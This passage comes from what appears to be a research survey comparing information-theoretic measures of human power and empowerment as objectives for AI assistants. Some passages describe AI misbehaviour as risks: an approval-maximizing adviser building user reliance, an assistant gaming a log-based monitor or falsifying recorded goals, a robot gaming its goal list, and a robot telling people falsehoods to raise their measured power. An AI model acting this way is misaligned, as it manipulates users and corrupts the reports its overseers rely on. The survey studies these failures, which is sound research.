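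| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 3.32 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 4.08 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Empowerment keeps rising because it depends only on which options the person could pick. Individual power at $\zeta = 2$ falls after 19 options, and beyond 364 it is lower than with a single option. This fall requires both the mistakes and the preference for reliability. At $\zeta = 1$, individual power keeps rising slowly towards 4.33 bits.

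This is an advantage over empowerment if long menus confuse people, but the result depends heavily on the model of how they err. Under this model, a reader in a library with 100,000 books finds the book they want about once in 5,000 tries, and their individual power is about −8 bits. A real reader would use the catalogue, so extra books would hardly affect their chances. The best menu size also changes quickly with $\beta$, from 19 options at $\beta = 3$ to about 147 at $\beta = 5$, so an evaluator who underestimates $\beta$ will conclude that people are better off with far fewer options.

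Channel capacity could also account for mistakes if we take the channel's input to be the option the person wants, instead of the option they pick. Mistakes then become noise. At $\beta = 3$, this capacity peaks at 1.45 bits with nine options and drops to 0.48 bits with 100. An information-theoretic measure can therefore penalize overwhelming menus, but it requires a model of how people turn wishes into actions, which the standard definition of empowerment leaves out.

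### Oberman's four requirements

Oberman wants to measure how much power a person loses to an AI that can only give advice. He sets four requirements for a measure in this setting:

1. It must not depend on a distribution over reward functions, because the person has one particular utility function.
2. It must track the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
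3. The AI's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and equal to that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
4. Subtraction must give a meaningful loss, the gap between what the person could originally attain and what they attain now.

Oberman concludes that POWER fails the first two, because it needs a distribution over rewards and because a state that brings plenty of reward whatever the agent does would have high POWER even if the agent had no control. The second objection holds when the distribution favours particular states, but not when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. In that case, a state without choices always scores the average reward, as in the first two rows of the table above. Subtracting that average gives a score of zero without choice, 0.083 for the two-action channel and 0.167 for two reliable actions.

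Empowerment meets the first two requirements but fails the fourth, because a loss in bits doesn't measure what the person can still attain by their own standards. For example, losing the choice between two colours of lampshade and losing the choice between two medical treatments are both losses of 1 bit. This criticism seems right, but meeting the fourth requirement in full requires knowing the person's utility function. Klyubin and colleagues, and later Heitzig and Potham, built their measures to work without that knowledge. Oberman himself keeps empowerment as a sanity check.

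The partial order meets every requirement that can be stated for it, but it doesn't give a number. Oberman doesn't score individual power against the list of requirements. He calls individual power the closest recent construction to his own and says it could serve in his analysis, which requires only that a measure never contradict the partial order. Individual power satisfies this for fully rational people but not for people who make mistakes. For them, a menu of 100 options scores lower than a menu of 19 of those options, even though it allows every future that the smaller menu allows.

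Individual power would also have trouble meeting the first requirement, because adding up all goals equally amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over them. Suppose exactly one of $N$ outcomes is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. For a rational person in a one-step world, individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is then $\log_2(N \times \text{POWER})$.

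### The dispute over reward distributions

Turner and colleagues agree that POWER depends on the distribution. If only being shut down brings reward, then being shut down has maximal POWER. But they reply that some rankings hold for most distributions. In their main example, an agent can go left or right. The futures on the right include some extra ones as well as a copy of those on the left, with different states in the same roles. If a distribution favours the left, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies gives a distribution that favours the right. They use this kind of symmetry to prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

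Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to what people infer from such results. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that an agent cares so little about the consequences that it is willing to disempower humanity. This is a good objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It doesn't count against POWER as a score for a state, since a person can have a lot of power without wanting more.

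Power is harder to compare when neither state's futures contain a copy of the other's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies this case using decision trees and arbitrary utilities over final outcomes, so his results don't depend on discounted rewards. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a distribution that is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change their probability, and regular, meaning that it rules out no region of utility functions. He defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that neither power nor any other such instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The idea is more predictive for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which makes sense because an agent that could bring about anything could reach every future that its other options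 offer.

Symmetry isn't enough in the following case. One person can choose between two jobs and is certain to get the one they choose. Another can apply for any one of ten jobs, has a 30% chance of getting it, and otherwise ends up in an eleventh.

| Measure | Two certain jobs | Ten uncertain jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.623 |
| POWER, one outcome in 100 is worth anything | 0.020 | 0.037 |
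| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1.00 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1.00 bits | 0.48 bits |

Both distributions used for POWER treat all outcomes alike, but they rank the two people in opposite ways. Two certain offers are better if most jobs would suit a person reasonably well, while ten long shots are better if only one job in a hundred would do. The second distribution isn't regular because it excludes most utility functions, but mixing in 1% of the first makes it regular without changing its ranking.

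The two people have nearly equal empowerment, at 1 bit and 0.997 bits. The formula for empowerment contains no reward distribution, but it still fixes how many uncertain options are worth one certain choice, so its result is no more neutral than those of the other measures. An evaluator who doesn't know what the two people want could compute several of these scores and report a ranking only where the scores agree.

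## Whether a high score means a person can reach their goals

The example of the two job seekers showed that empowerment and individual power can rank people differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate the two scores through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. They prove that people who can reliably reach a range of goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. But someone can have any amount of empowerment and still be unable to reach a single goal.

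### Goal revelation

The setting is one person and one robot. The person has one of $N$ possible goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. The robot doesn't know the goal, so its behaviour can't depend on it. An observer who doesn't know the goal either watches the whole course of events, $\xi$. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about the goal on average:

$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G; \xi \mid s) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

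Suppose a hall opens onto four rooms, and a person is equally likely to want to be in any of them. If they always walk straight to the room they want, the observer learns the goal for certain, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. If they stand still whichever room they want, goal revelation is 0 bits.

Goal revelation can be below its maximum because different actions have results that look alike, or because people with different goals act in the same way. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however reliably the person acts.

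### The chain of inequalities

The main result puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G; \xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_h(s).$$

The first quantity, $B(s)$, is a lower bound that we can compute from individual power. The second is goal revelation, the third is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the course of events, and the last is empowerment in its closed-loop, whole-trajectory form.

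The inequality on the right is the easiest to prove. Empowerment is the maximum directed information that any behaviour could produce. The person's actual behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, is one of those behaviours, so it can't produce more than that maximum. The gap between the two can be very large without anything being wrong, because someone with one of four possible goals needs at most 2 bits of the channel to pursue it.

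The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Once we know all the actions and events so far, learning the goal tells us nothing more about the next state. The goal therefore can't add more information to the course of events than the actions do. The proof uses directed information because people also react to events. Suppose someone tosses a coin and a person says "yes" if it lands on the side they hoped for. The coin alone reveals nothing about which side that was, but the coin and the "yes" together reveal it. The usual proof for mutual information assumes that people don't react to events in this way.

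The difference between these two quantities is the influence that the goal doesn't explain. Someone who picks at random between two doors to the same room adds 1 bit of this influence. If a person always acts the same way given the same goal and history, they add none, and the two quantities are equal.

This step also depends on the robot not knowing the person's goal. If a carer already knows what someone wants for dinner and cooks it, the meal reveals the goal even though the person did nothing. Goal revelation can then be higher than empowerment, and a person with no empowerment can still get what they want.

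The floor on the left comes from imagining how well the observer could guess. Suppose no course of events can satisfy two goals at once, all four goals are equally likely, and the person has an 80% chance of attaining whichever one they pursue. An observer who guesses the goal that the events satisfy will be right at least 80% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone with an error rate of $e$ can be:

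$$H(G \mid \xi, s) \le h_2(e) + e \log_2 (N-1).$$

Here $h_2(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the other term accounts for the uncertainty about which other goal is correct if the guess is wrong. With $e = 0.2$ and $N = 4$, the limit is $0.72 + 0.32 = 1.04$ bits. The observer must therefore have learned at least 0.96 of the 2 bits.

In general, the floor uses the error rate $e = 1 - 2^{W_h(s)}/N$, where $W_h(s)$ is individual power. The floor is zero if this error rate is no better than that of random guessing. At $\zeta = 1$, without discounting, $2^{W_h(s)}/N$ is the person's average chance of success. At $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the floor in this example drops to 0.49 bits. The person doesn't have to be rational, since mistakes just lower their chances. But if those chances come from a robot's model of the person, the floor applies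 to the modelled person, who may be more competent than the real one.

The chain shows that this lower bound on individual power can't exceed empowerment, but individual power itself can. Suppose that when the person in the example fails, they are equally likely to land in each of the other three rooms. Then at $\zeta = 1$, all four quantities in the chain, including empowerment, are 0.96 bits, while individual power is 1.68 bits.

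Low empowerment therefore limits a person's average success across different goals. If four goals are equally likely and exclude one another, someone with half a bit of empowerment can succeed at most about 65% of the time on average. With 0 bits, the limit is 25%, which luck alone could achieve. These limits assume, as before, that nobody who already knows the person's goal is helping.

### The toggle board

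To show that a person can have high empowerment without being able to reach their goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a board with seven on/off toggles to the hall with four rooms. The person has three steps, and at each one they can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. Once they enter a room, they stay there. The robot can either make the toggles work and keep the doors shut, or open the doors and freeze the toggles.

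If the toggles work, the person can flip one of seven toggles or change nothing at each of the three steps. This gives $8^3 = 512$ different sequences of events, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or keep waiting, which gives only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Toggles work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
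| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the wanted room | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximizes this person's empowerment will therefore shut them out of every room they might want to enter. The person could use the toggles to signal which room they want, which would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, but the door would stay shut.

The result also holds if we count only the final state. The person can leave the board in 64 different patterns, which is 6 bits, while the doors offer four rooms and the hall, or 2.32 bits. It also holds with fewer than seven toggles. If we count whole trajectories over three steps, two toggles give 4.75 bits, which is more than the doors give. Each extra step widens the gap, because it multiplies the possible histories of the board but adds only four ways to enter a room.

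The example is artificial, but such situations seem common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world, since we care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. An online service with hundreds of display settings and no way to cancel a subscription resembles the toggle board.

### When empowerment does guarantee something

Some proofs, however, seem to suggest that a high score does mean a person can reach their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward a person obtains. This holds even if the person makes mistakes, as long as they choose better actions more often. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in worlds with finitely many states,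 the empowerment of an agent's present state gives a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward it learns about only later.

Both results depend on assumptions about what people might want. The first assumes that rewards are drawn uniformly over all possible states and that every state is reachable in the long run. The second assumes an isotropic distribution of rewards, meaning roughly that no kind of reward is more likely than another. If a person were as likely to care about any pattern of toggles as about any room, the board would be worth more to them than the doors. But in the toggle board example, only the rooms matter. Ji and colleagues prove that when the distribution favours some kinds of reward, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation.

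They also show that the guarantee can fail when states are continuous, even for rewards that vary smoothly. For example, a thermostat with a thousand settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees provides about 10 bits of empowerment if the sensor can distinguish the settings, but the choice of setting has little effect on anyone's comfort.

The disagreement is therefore about how evenly human goals cover the possible states of the world. An even spread seems very unlikely for people in ordinary environments. It is a more reasonable starting assumption for a robot that will receive an arbitrary task later, which is closer to the case Ji and colleagues have in mind.

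### Scrambled commands

Unlike empowerment, goal revelation ignores the toggles, but a high score doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and each works 90% of the time. Otherwise the machine jams in the same way whichever button the person presses. An observer who sees a drink knows what the person wanted, and one who sees a jam learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

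Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that a person who wants tea presses "tea" and gets coffee 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the drink, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the two buttons still lead to different drinks. Mutual information depends on how well the results distinguish the goals, and swapping the labels doesn't affect that. But the chance of success falls from 90% to zero, and the floor based on individual power falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

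This assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. Anyone who noticed the swap would press the other one and again get the right drink 90% of the time. For them, the unchanged empowerment is the better description, as it was for the robot that always did the opposite of what someone asked. The failure matters when people don't know how the controls work, or when the controls change faster than they can learn them. Users of an AI system that updates often could well be in this position.

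Designers could try to detect scrambling from how people behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Reddy, Levine and Dragan to also reward an interface for how consistently the user's commands depend on the situation. The proposal assumes that people give more erratic commands when an interface is unintuitive. Designers could avoid this assumption by measuring whether people reach their goals, but they would need to know which outcome counts as success for each goal.

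### How often the scores agree

The toggle board and the swapped wires show that the scores can diverge completely, but not how often they do. To find out, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random states, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes with probabilities that depend on the action. The five outcomes are also the five possible goals, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the one they want.

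The order of the chain held in every state. The averages were 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 bits for goal revelation and 0.274 bits for the floor. With five goals, goal revelation can be at most 2.32 bits. Noise in the outcomes caused most of the average shortfall from that maximum, 1.69 bits. Another 0.14 bits came from different goals sharing the same best action, which happened in about a third of the states.

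In 57.8% of the environments, the same one of the 50 states had both the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result to a coin flip. The disagreements tended to be small, since the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state less often, in 41.8% of the environments.

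This is fairly good agreement, but the setup favours it, as the paper acknowledges. Every outcome is a possible goal, so the person has no useless controls like the toggles. Nobody has swapped the commands, and the person knows exactly what each action does. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. The simulation doesn't show how well the scores would agree in a world full of details that nobody cares about, and enough such details could remove the agreement.

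### A floor from interaction logs

The floor based on individual power requires a person's chance of attaining goals they may never have had, which no record of their behaviour can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two averages that a log can provide. One is the success rate $\bar P$, the share of episodes in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is $\bar K$, the average number of goals on the list that an episode satisfied, whether or not the person wanted them. Then

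$$\text{Rev}(s) \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K / N} + (1 - \bar P) \log_2 \frac{1 - \bar P}{1 - \bar K / N}.$$

The ratio $\bar K/N$ is the success rate we would get by pairing each episode with a goal drawn at random from the list. The right-hand side is the divergence between the real success rate and this chance rate. It is a lower bound because it uses only whether each episode satisfied the goal, and discarding the other details can't increase a divergence. The goals can overlap.

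Suppose an assistant's users have four possible goals, attain the one they pursue in 80% of episodes, and satisfy one goal per episode on average. The chance rate is 25%, and the floor is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.25} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.75} = 0.96 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 2. This matches the result from Fano's inequality above, as it always does when $\bar K = 1$ and the success rates are equal. With only 100 episodes, the true success rate could easily be 72% or 88%, so the floor could be anywhere between 0.70 and 1.28 bits.

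Unlike the success rate alone, the floor subtracts luck. If each episode satisfies 3.2 of the four goals on average whatever people do, they will succeed 80% of the time, but the floor will be zero. When the assistant doesn't know the goal in advance, goal revelation can't be higher than empowerment, so the log also gives a lower bound on the users' empowerment without any model of the world.

To compute it, we need a list of goals, a rule for dividing the log into episodes, a record of the goal each person was pursuing, and a reliable test of which goals each episode satisfied. The record of goals is probably the hardest to get, since people often don't state their goals. The formula also assumes that all the goals are equally common. Suppose there are four goals, 90% of users want the same one, and the assistant delivers it to everybody regardless of what they do. The success rate is 90%,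 and the formula gives 1.37 bits, although the users have no influence. We can correct this by pairing the episodes with goals drawn at their real frequencies. The chance rate is then also 90%, so the floor is zero.

The floor is also positive when people do worse than chance. For the drinks machine, it is 0.65 bits with the correct wiring and 0.86 bits with the wires swapped. A monitor that tracked only the floor would therefore report an improvement after the swap, even though everyone had stopped getting the drink they wanted. Any report of the floor has to include the success rate as well.

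Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system, not as a reward in training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, if the goals overlap, an assistant could earn the full 2 bits by satisfying every goal except the one the person was pursuing. If the assistant also records what each person wanted, it could write down whichever goal it had satisfied.

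### The case for leaving goals out

Despite these failures, there are reasons to measure power without reference to goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the main ones: people may not know their own goals, may change them, and may act in ways that don't serve them. An assistant that infers a goal from behaviour can therefore get it wrong, and may do harm by pursuing the wrong goal effectively. *AvE* (2020), an earlier proposal for assistants that keep a person's options open, recommends the goal-free approach where goals are too hard to infer or a wrong guess would be too risky.

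This is a strong argument against relying entirely on one inferred goal. It is weaker against individual power, which doesn't depend on inferring a goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses the same premises, that human goals change and that behaviour doesn't identify them, to justify using individual power.

But someone still has to list the possible goals, and their choice can determine the result. If the four rooms are the only goals, individual power (ignoring discounting) is 2 bits when the doors work, and the board has no value. If we add a goal for turning on each of the seven toggles, the board offers seven attainable goals, or 2.81 bits, and scores higher than the doors on individual power too. Making every possible state a goal, as *A Fair Objective* suggests, gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. This removes one way to manipulate the result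 but brings back the original problem.

The choice of list is particularly risky if the AI system can influence it. A robot that maximizes people's ability to reach the listed goals would score better if those goals were easy, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that it could game the list in this way. *A Fair Objective* raises a similar concern, that training could produce convenient but inaccurate goal sets and a kind of wishful thinking. It also suggests a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. The toggles would then matter less if people rarely showed interest in them, but some of the risk of inferring goals wrongly would return.

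Empowerment also requires this choice, because somebody has to choose the sensor. If the sensor registers only which room the person is in, the toggle board scores 0 bits and the open doors still score 3.70, so empowerment now ranks them correctly. But choosing that sensor means deciding that rooms matter and toggles don't, which is the same judgment needed to write a list of goals. A written list at least makes that judgment easy for others to inspect and dispute.

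## Influence that works through other agents and what they want

In a list of goals, what people want is fixed, but people often get their way by changing what somebody else wants. The formula for empowerment has no term for wants, so whether it captures this kind of influence depends on how we model the other person.

Suppose B always sets a four-position switch to the position B wants, which at first is position 3. A can't touch the switch and can only talk to B. If nothing A says changes what B wants, B chooses position 3 after every message. The channel from A's messages to the switch then has identical rows, so A has 0 bits of empowerment over the switch.

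The score is still 0 bits if A also wants position 3 and so gets what it wants every time. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck, and here A is only lucky, because the outcome suits A but A can't change it. If we measured power by how often people get what they want, A would have a perfect score.

Individual power avoids this mistake differently. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* computes it for each person by averaging everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If B's four possible goals are equally likely, A has a 25% chance of getting any given position. A's individual power is then 0 bits at $\zeta = 1$ and −2 bits at $\zeta = 2$, even if B in fact always wants what A wants.

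### When persuasion counts

Now suppose A must send one of two messages, one in favour of position 1 and the other for position 2. Either message makes B want the position it names. B then picks that position 90% of the time and the other of the two 10% of the time. A's empowerment is 0.531 bits, the same as for the lamp with the loose contact, so empowerment does count this persuasion. If A may also stay silent, B leaves the switch at position 3, and this extra result raises A's empowerment to 1.29 bits.

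To see when persuasion counts, write $m$ for A's message, $w$ for what B wants after hearing it, and $s'$ for the position of the switch. If A's words affect the switch only through B's wants, then

$$p(s' \mid m) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid m)\, \pi_B(s' \mid w).$$

A scores 0 bits exactly when this distribution is the same for every message. That can happen even if A has influence, because the model may leave out how messages change what B wants, or the horizon may be too short. If A speaks in the first step and B sets the switch in the second, A's one-step score for the switch is 0 bits.

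An evaluator can easily leave out the effect of A's messages by accident. Suppose the evaluator finds in old records that B chose position 3 on 70% of days and each of the others on 10%, and uses these percentages as B's policy regardless of A's message. Averaging over this policy gives the same mix of positions for every message, so A scores 0 bits. The evaluator can still assume that B follows the same rule every day, as long as the rule takes A's message as an input.

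We can also count B's wants as part of the result. A fully determines which of the two positions B wants, so A has 1 bit of influence over B's wants, but only 0.531 bits over the switch because B sometimes slips. In general, if A can affect the switch only through B's wants, A can't have more influence over the switch than over those wants.

### What the scores leave out

B's own empowerment stays at 2 bits however A reshapes B's wants. To compute it, we set B's action from outside, and the switch goes wherever B puts it. The result depends only on which positions B could choose, whatever B wants. Individual power doesn't change either, because it sums over all of B's possible goals, regardless of which one B has. A could therefore make B want whatever A mentioned last, and B would lose all independence of judgment without either measure changing.

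Empowerment also doesn't measure how much is at stake. If A can reliably talk a government into either of two policies, A has 1 bit, the same as someone who can turn a lamp on or off. Each policy may change millions of lives, but including more of these consequences in the sensor doesn't raise A's empowerment, because A still has only two messages and the capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of messages. If the government followed A's instructions on ten separate yes-or-no questions, A would have 10 bits. That increase makes sense, since lasting obedience gives A more control than a single change of policy, but A would also have 10 bits from controlling ten lamps.

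A third omission is influence over people who comply without being told. Suppose A is B's employer, and B, unprompted, sets the switch to the position B knows A prefers, for fear of losing the job. No message from A would make a difference that day, so A has 0 bits of empowerment over the switch. But if A's preference changed and B learned of it, the switch would change too. A channel with A's preference as its input, instead of A's actions, would have a capacity of 2 bits.

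Goal revelation uses A's goal as its input, so it would be 2 bits here if A were equally likely to prefer any position of the switch, whether B feared A or was a friend who liked to please A. To tell these two cases apart, we need to know what A could do to B afterwards. A's empowerment over B's job is 1 bit, because A can dismiss B or keep B on, but that score doesn't measure any connection between B's job and the switch.

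### Following advice out of habit

Oberman models influence over behaviour without changing wants. In his model, a person does what the adviser's message says with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they had intended. The advice gets between the person's intention and the result. If we take B's intention as the input to B's channel, B's empowerment falls as A's rises:

| How often B follows A's advice | A's empowerment over the switch | B's empowerment over the switch |
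|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 10% | 0.16 bits | 1.63 bits |
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 1.63 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Always | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Here A can recommend any of the four positions. A's score is for the case where B intends position 3 throughout, and B's score is for the case where A keeps recommending the same position.

The same behaviour can therefore give B very different empowerment scores. Suppose B follows A's advice nine times out of ten. If A has changed what B wants, B has 2 bits of empowerment. If B still wants something else and follows the advice out of habit, B has 0.16 bits. If B could drop the habit at any moment, we should probably take B's final choice as the input, which gives 2 bits again. We can't tell from a record of B's behaviour which description is right. An evaluator who reports that advice has lowered someone's empowerment therefore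 has to justify treating compliance as something other than the person's own choice.

Oberman also lets $\varepsilon$ change during the relationship:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, 69 such messages in a row raise $\varepsilon$ from 0 to one half.

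Oberman's main example shows when an adviser that maximizes the user's approval would send reliance-building messages. Each message lowers approval by 0.1 units now and raises it by at most 0.01 in every later round of the session, because users who already rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly. Each later round counts 5% less than the one before. A message in the first round therefore adds 0.097 units over the rest of a fifteen-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over the rest of a sixteen-round session. The best policy thus never builds reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round ones.

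Measuring an adviser's influence only once is therefore risky. On the first day, when B ignores A, A's empowerment over the switch is 0 bits, but we can't infer $\varepsilon$ a year later from that. Oberman proves that no check of the starting level alone can limit the eventual loss. Short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance, and a cap on $\varepsilon$ that the conversation can't change limits the loss in what B can guarantee. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice that B has already followed.

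The exact threshold of sixteen rounds depends on invented numbers, and real users may grow more sceptical with experience. The general result is more convincing because it requires only that reliance raises approval and that messages can build reliance.

Oberman measures B's power by what B can guarantee no matter what A says. If B wants position 3, B can guarantee it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose A always recommends whatever B already intended. B gets the intended position every time and has 2 bits of empowerment given A's actual behaviour, but B can still guarantee that position with probability only $1-\varepsilon$, because A could start recommending something else. Oberman connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does.

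### The faces of power

Political theorists have argued over cases like these since the 1950s. Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B insofar as A can make B act differently than B otherwise would. He measured this power as the difference between the probability that B does something if A intervenes and the probability that B does it if A does not. In the switch example, B chooses position 1 with probability 0.9 if A recommends it and 0 if A stays silent, so the difference is 0.9. Empowerment extends this kind of comparison to any number of actions and results. Dahl also wanted any statement of power to specify its scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect. A score in bits omits the scope, which is why persuading a government and switching a lamp get the same score.

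In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power has a second face, which is keeping matters from coming up for decision. If A locks positions 3 and 4 of the four-position switch before B arrives, B's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, even if B never finds out that the switch had four positions. Empowerment is well suited to detecting this kind of loss.

Empowerment is less reliable at showing who has the power to cause such a loss. If B wants position 1, the switch ends up there whether or not A locks the others, so the lock gives A 0 bits over the final position. If B wants position 3 but would settle for position 1, A's lock determines which of the two B chooses, which gives A 1 bit. B loses 1 bit in both cases. To detect control over an agenda, we should therefore look at both the influence of the person who sets it and the options of the people affected.

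Steven Lukes added a third dimension in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*. A may shape what B wants, so that B has no complaint and no conflict appears. In this case B's empowerment stays at 2 bits. B's satisfaction doesn't show that B is free of A's power, because on Lukes's account that power may have produced the satisfaction.

In a supplement to his paper, Oberman relates the three views to his model. Dahl's kind of power corresponds to the share of behaviour that follows the adviser, and agenda control corresponds to the decline in what the person can guarantee. Lukes's third dimension would change the person's utility function, which the model keeps fixed, and Oberman leaves it to future work.

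Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) come closer to Lukes's concern in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*. They argue that people gain social power partly by attracting the attention of others who can carry out their plans, and that a strong enough story can become part of how its audience understands the world, instead of one idea among several. This plausibly explains how A's words might have a lasting effect on B's wants. To measure that effect, we would still have to estimate how much each message changes the probability of each want.

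### Measuring influence between agents

Transfer empowerment, which Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed in 2017, is one of several proposed measures of influence between agents. It is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensor. For example, a human's transfer empowerment over a robot measures how much the human's actions can affect what the robot senses.

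Transfer empowerment depends heavily on what the receiving agent senses. If B's sensor registers A's words, A's two messages give A 1 bit of transfer empowerment over B, whether or not they persuade B. If the sensor registers only the final position of the switch, A has 0.531 bits when A persuades B 90% of the time and 0 when B can't be persuaded.

Coupled empowerment combines several such scores. Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton introduced it in 2016 for companion characters in computer games. The companion tries to keep both its own empowerment and the player's high, and a transfer term keeps the two agents relevant to each other. The measure doesn't require information about the player's goals, so it can't show whether the companion has changed them.

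In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed a reward for social influence, which Shah and colleagues describe as a reward for having a causal effect on other agents' actions, whether or not the effect benefits anyone. The agent compares what another agent is likely to do after its actual action with what the other would be likely to do on average, over the actions it might have taken instead. In the switch example, A's reward for a message $m$ is

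$$\sum_b p(b \mid m) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\, p(b \mid m')},$$

where $b$ is the position B chooses. This is the quantity $D(a)$ from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but it uses A's actual message probabilities instead of the best ones.

The reward therefore measures the influence A exercises, not the influence A could have. If A sends the two messages equally often, the average reward is 0.531 bits, which equals the capacity. If A recommends position 1 nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.21 bits. A then gets 0.04 bits for the usual message and 1.79 for the rare one, because B's response to the usual message is close to B's average behavior. If A always recommends position 1, as a person might promote a single opinion for years, the reward is zero even though B still picks that position 90% of the time.

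In the multi-agent empowerment of Shah and colleagues, an agent can also act to maximize another agent's empowerment. When one of two linked pendulums did this, the other could stand upright with motors that were too weak when each pendulum maximized only its own empowerment. Increasing a partner's options in this way is different from increasing one's own influence over the partner.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Each agent could also steer a little, and its sensor registered only its own heading. When the agents did not maximize empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment fell as each agent lost control over its heading. When every agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average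 empowerment stayed much higher.

In another run with 100 agents, 99 of them maximized the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's score rose and it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up much of their own freedom to turn. They supported the leader only because the researchers gave them that objective. They have no opinions to change, though an outside observer might mistake their uniform behaviour for obedience or a shared opinion.

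The method computes how strongly each agent's actions affect every other agent's future, but only to count those effects as noise. The same numbers could be used as a channel from one agent to another, which would give transfer empowerment. Shah and colleagues say empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but leave this to future work.

| Measure | What varies | Where we look for an effect | Does it represent wants? |
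|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer empowerment | One agent's actions | Another agent's sensor | Only if the sensor registers them |
| Coupled empowerment | Both agents' actions | Both agents' sensors | Only if a sensor registers them |
| Social-influence reward | One agent's actions, at their usual frequencies | Another agent's next action | No, although a change of mind may cause the effect |
| Multi-agent empowerment | Each agent's actions | The same agent's future state | No |

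*A Fair Objective* represents possible goals, but it doesn't let one person gain power by changing another's goal. It also leaves people's influence over one another's power to later research. The paper warns that its robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if correct beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. For example, if two neighbours would each clear a shared path only if they expected the other to help, a robot might falsely tell each of them that the other had already agreed. Both would then help, and both would gain power on this measure. The paper suggests a penalty for leaving people with beliefs that differ from the robot's own model of human behaviour.

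### How far AI systems change people's minds

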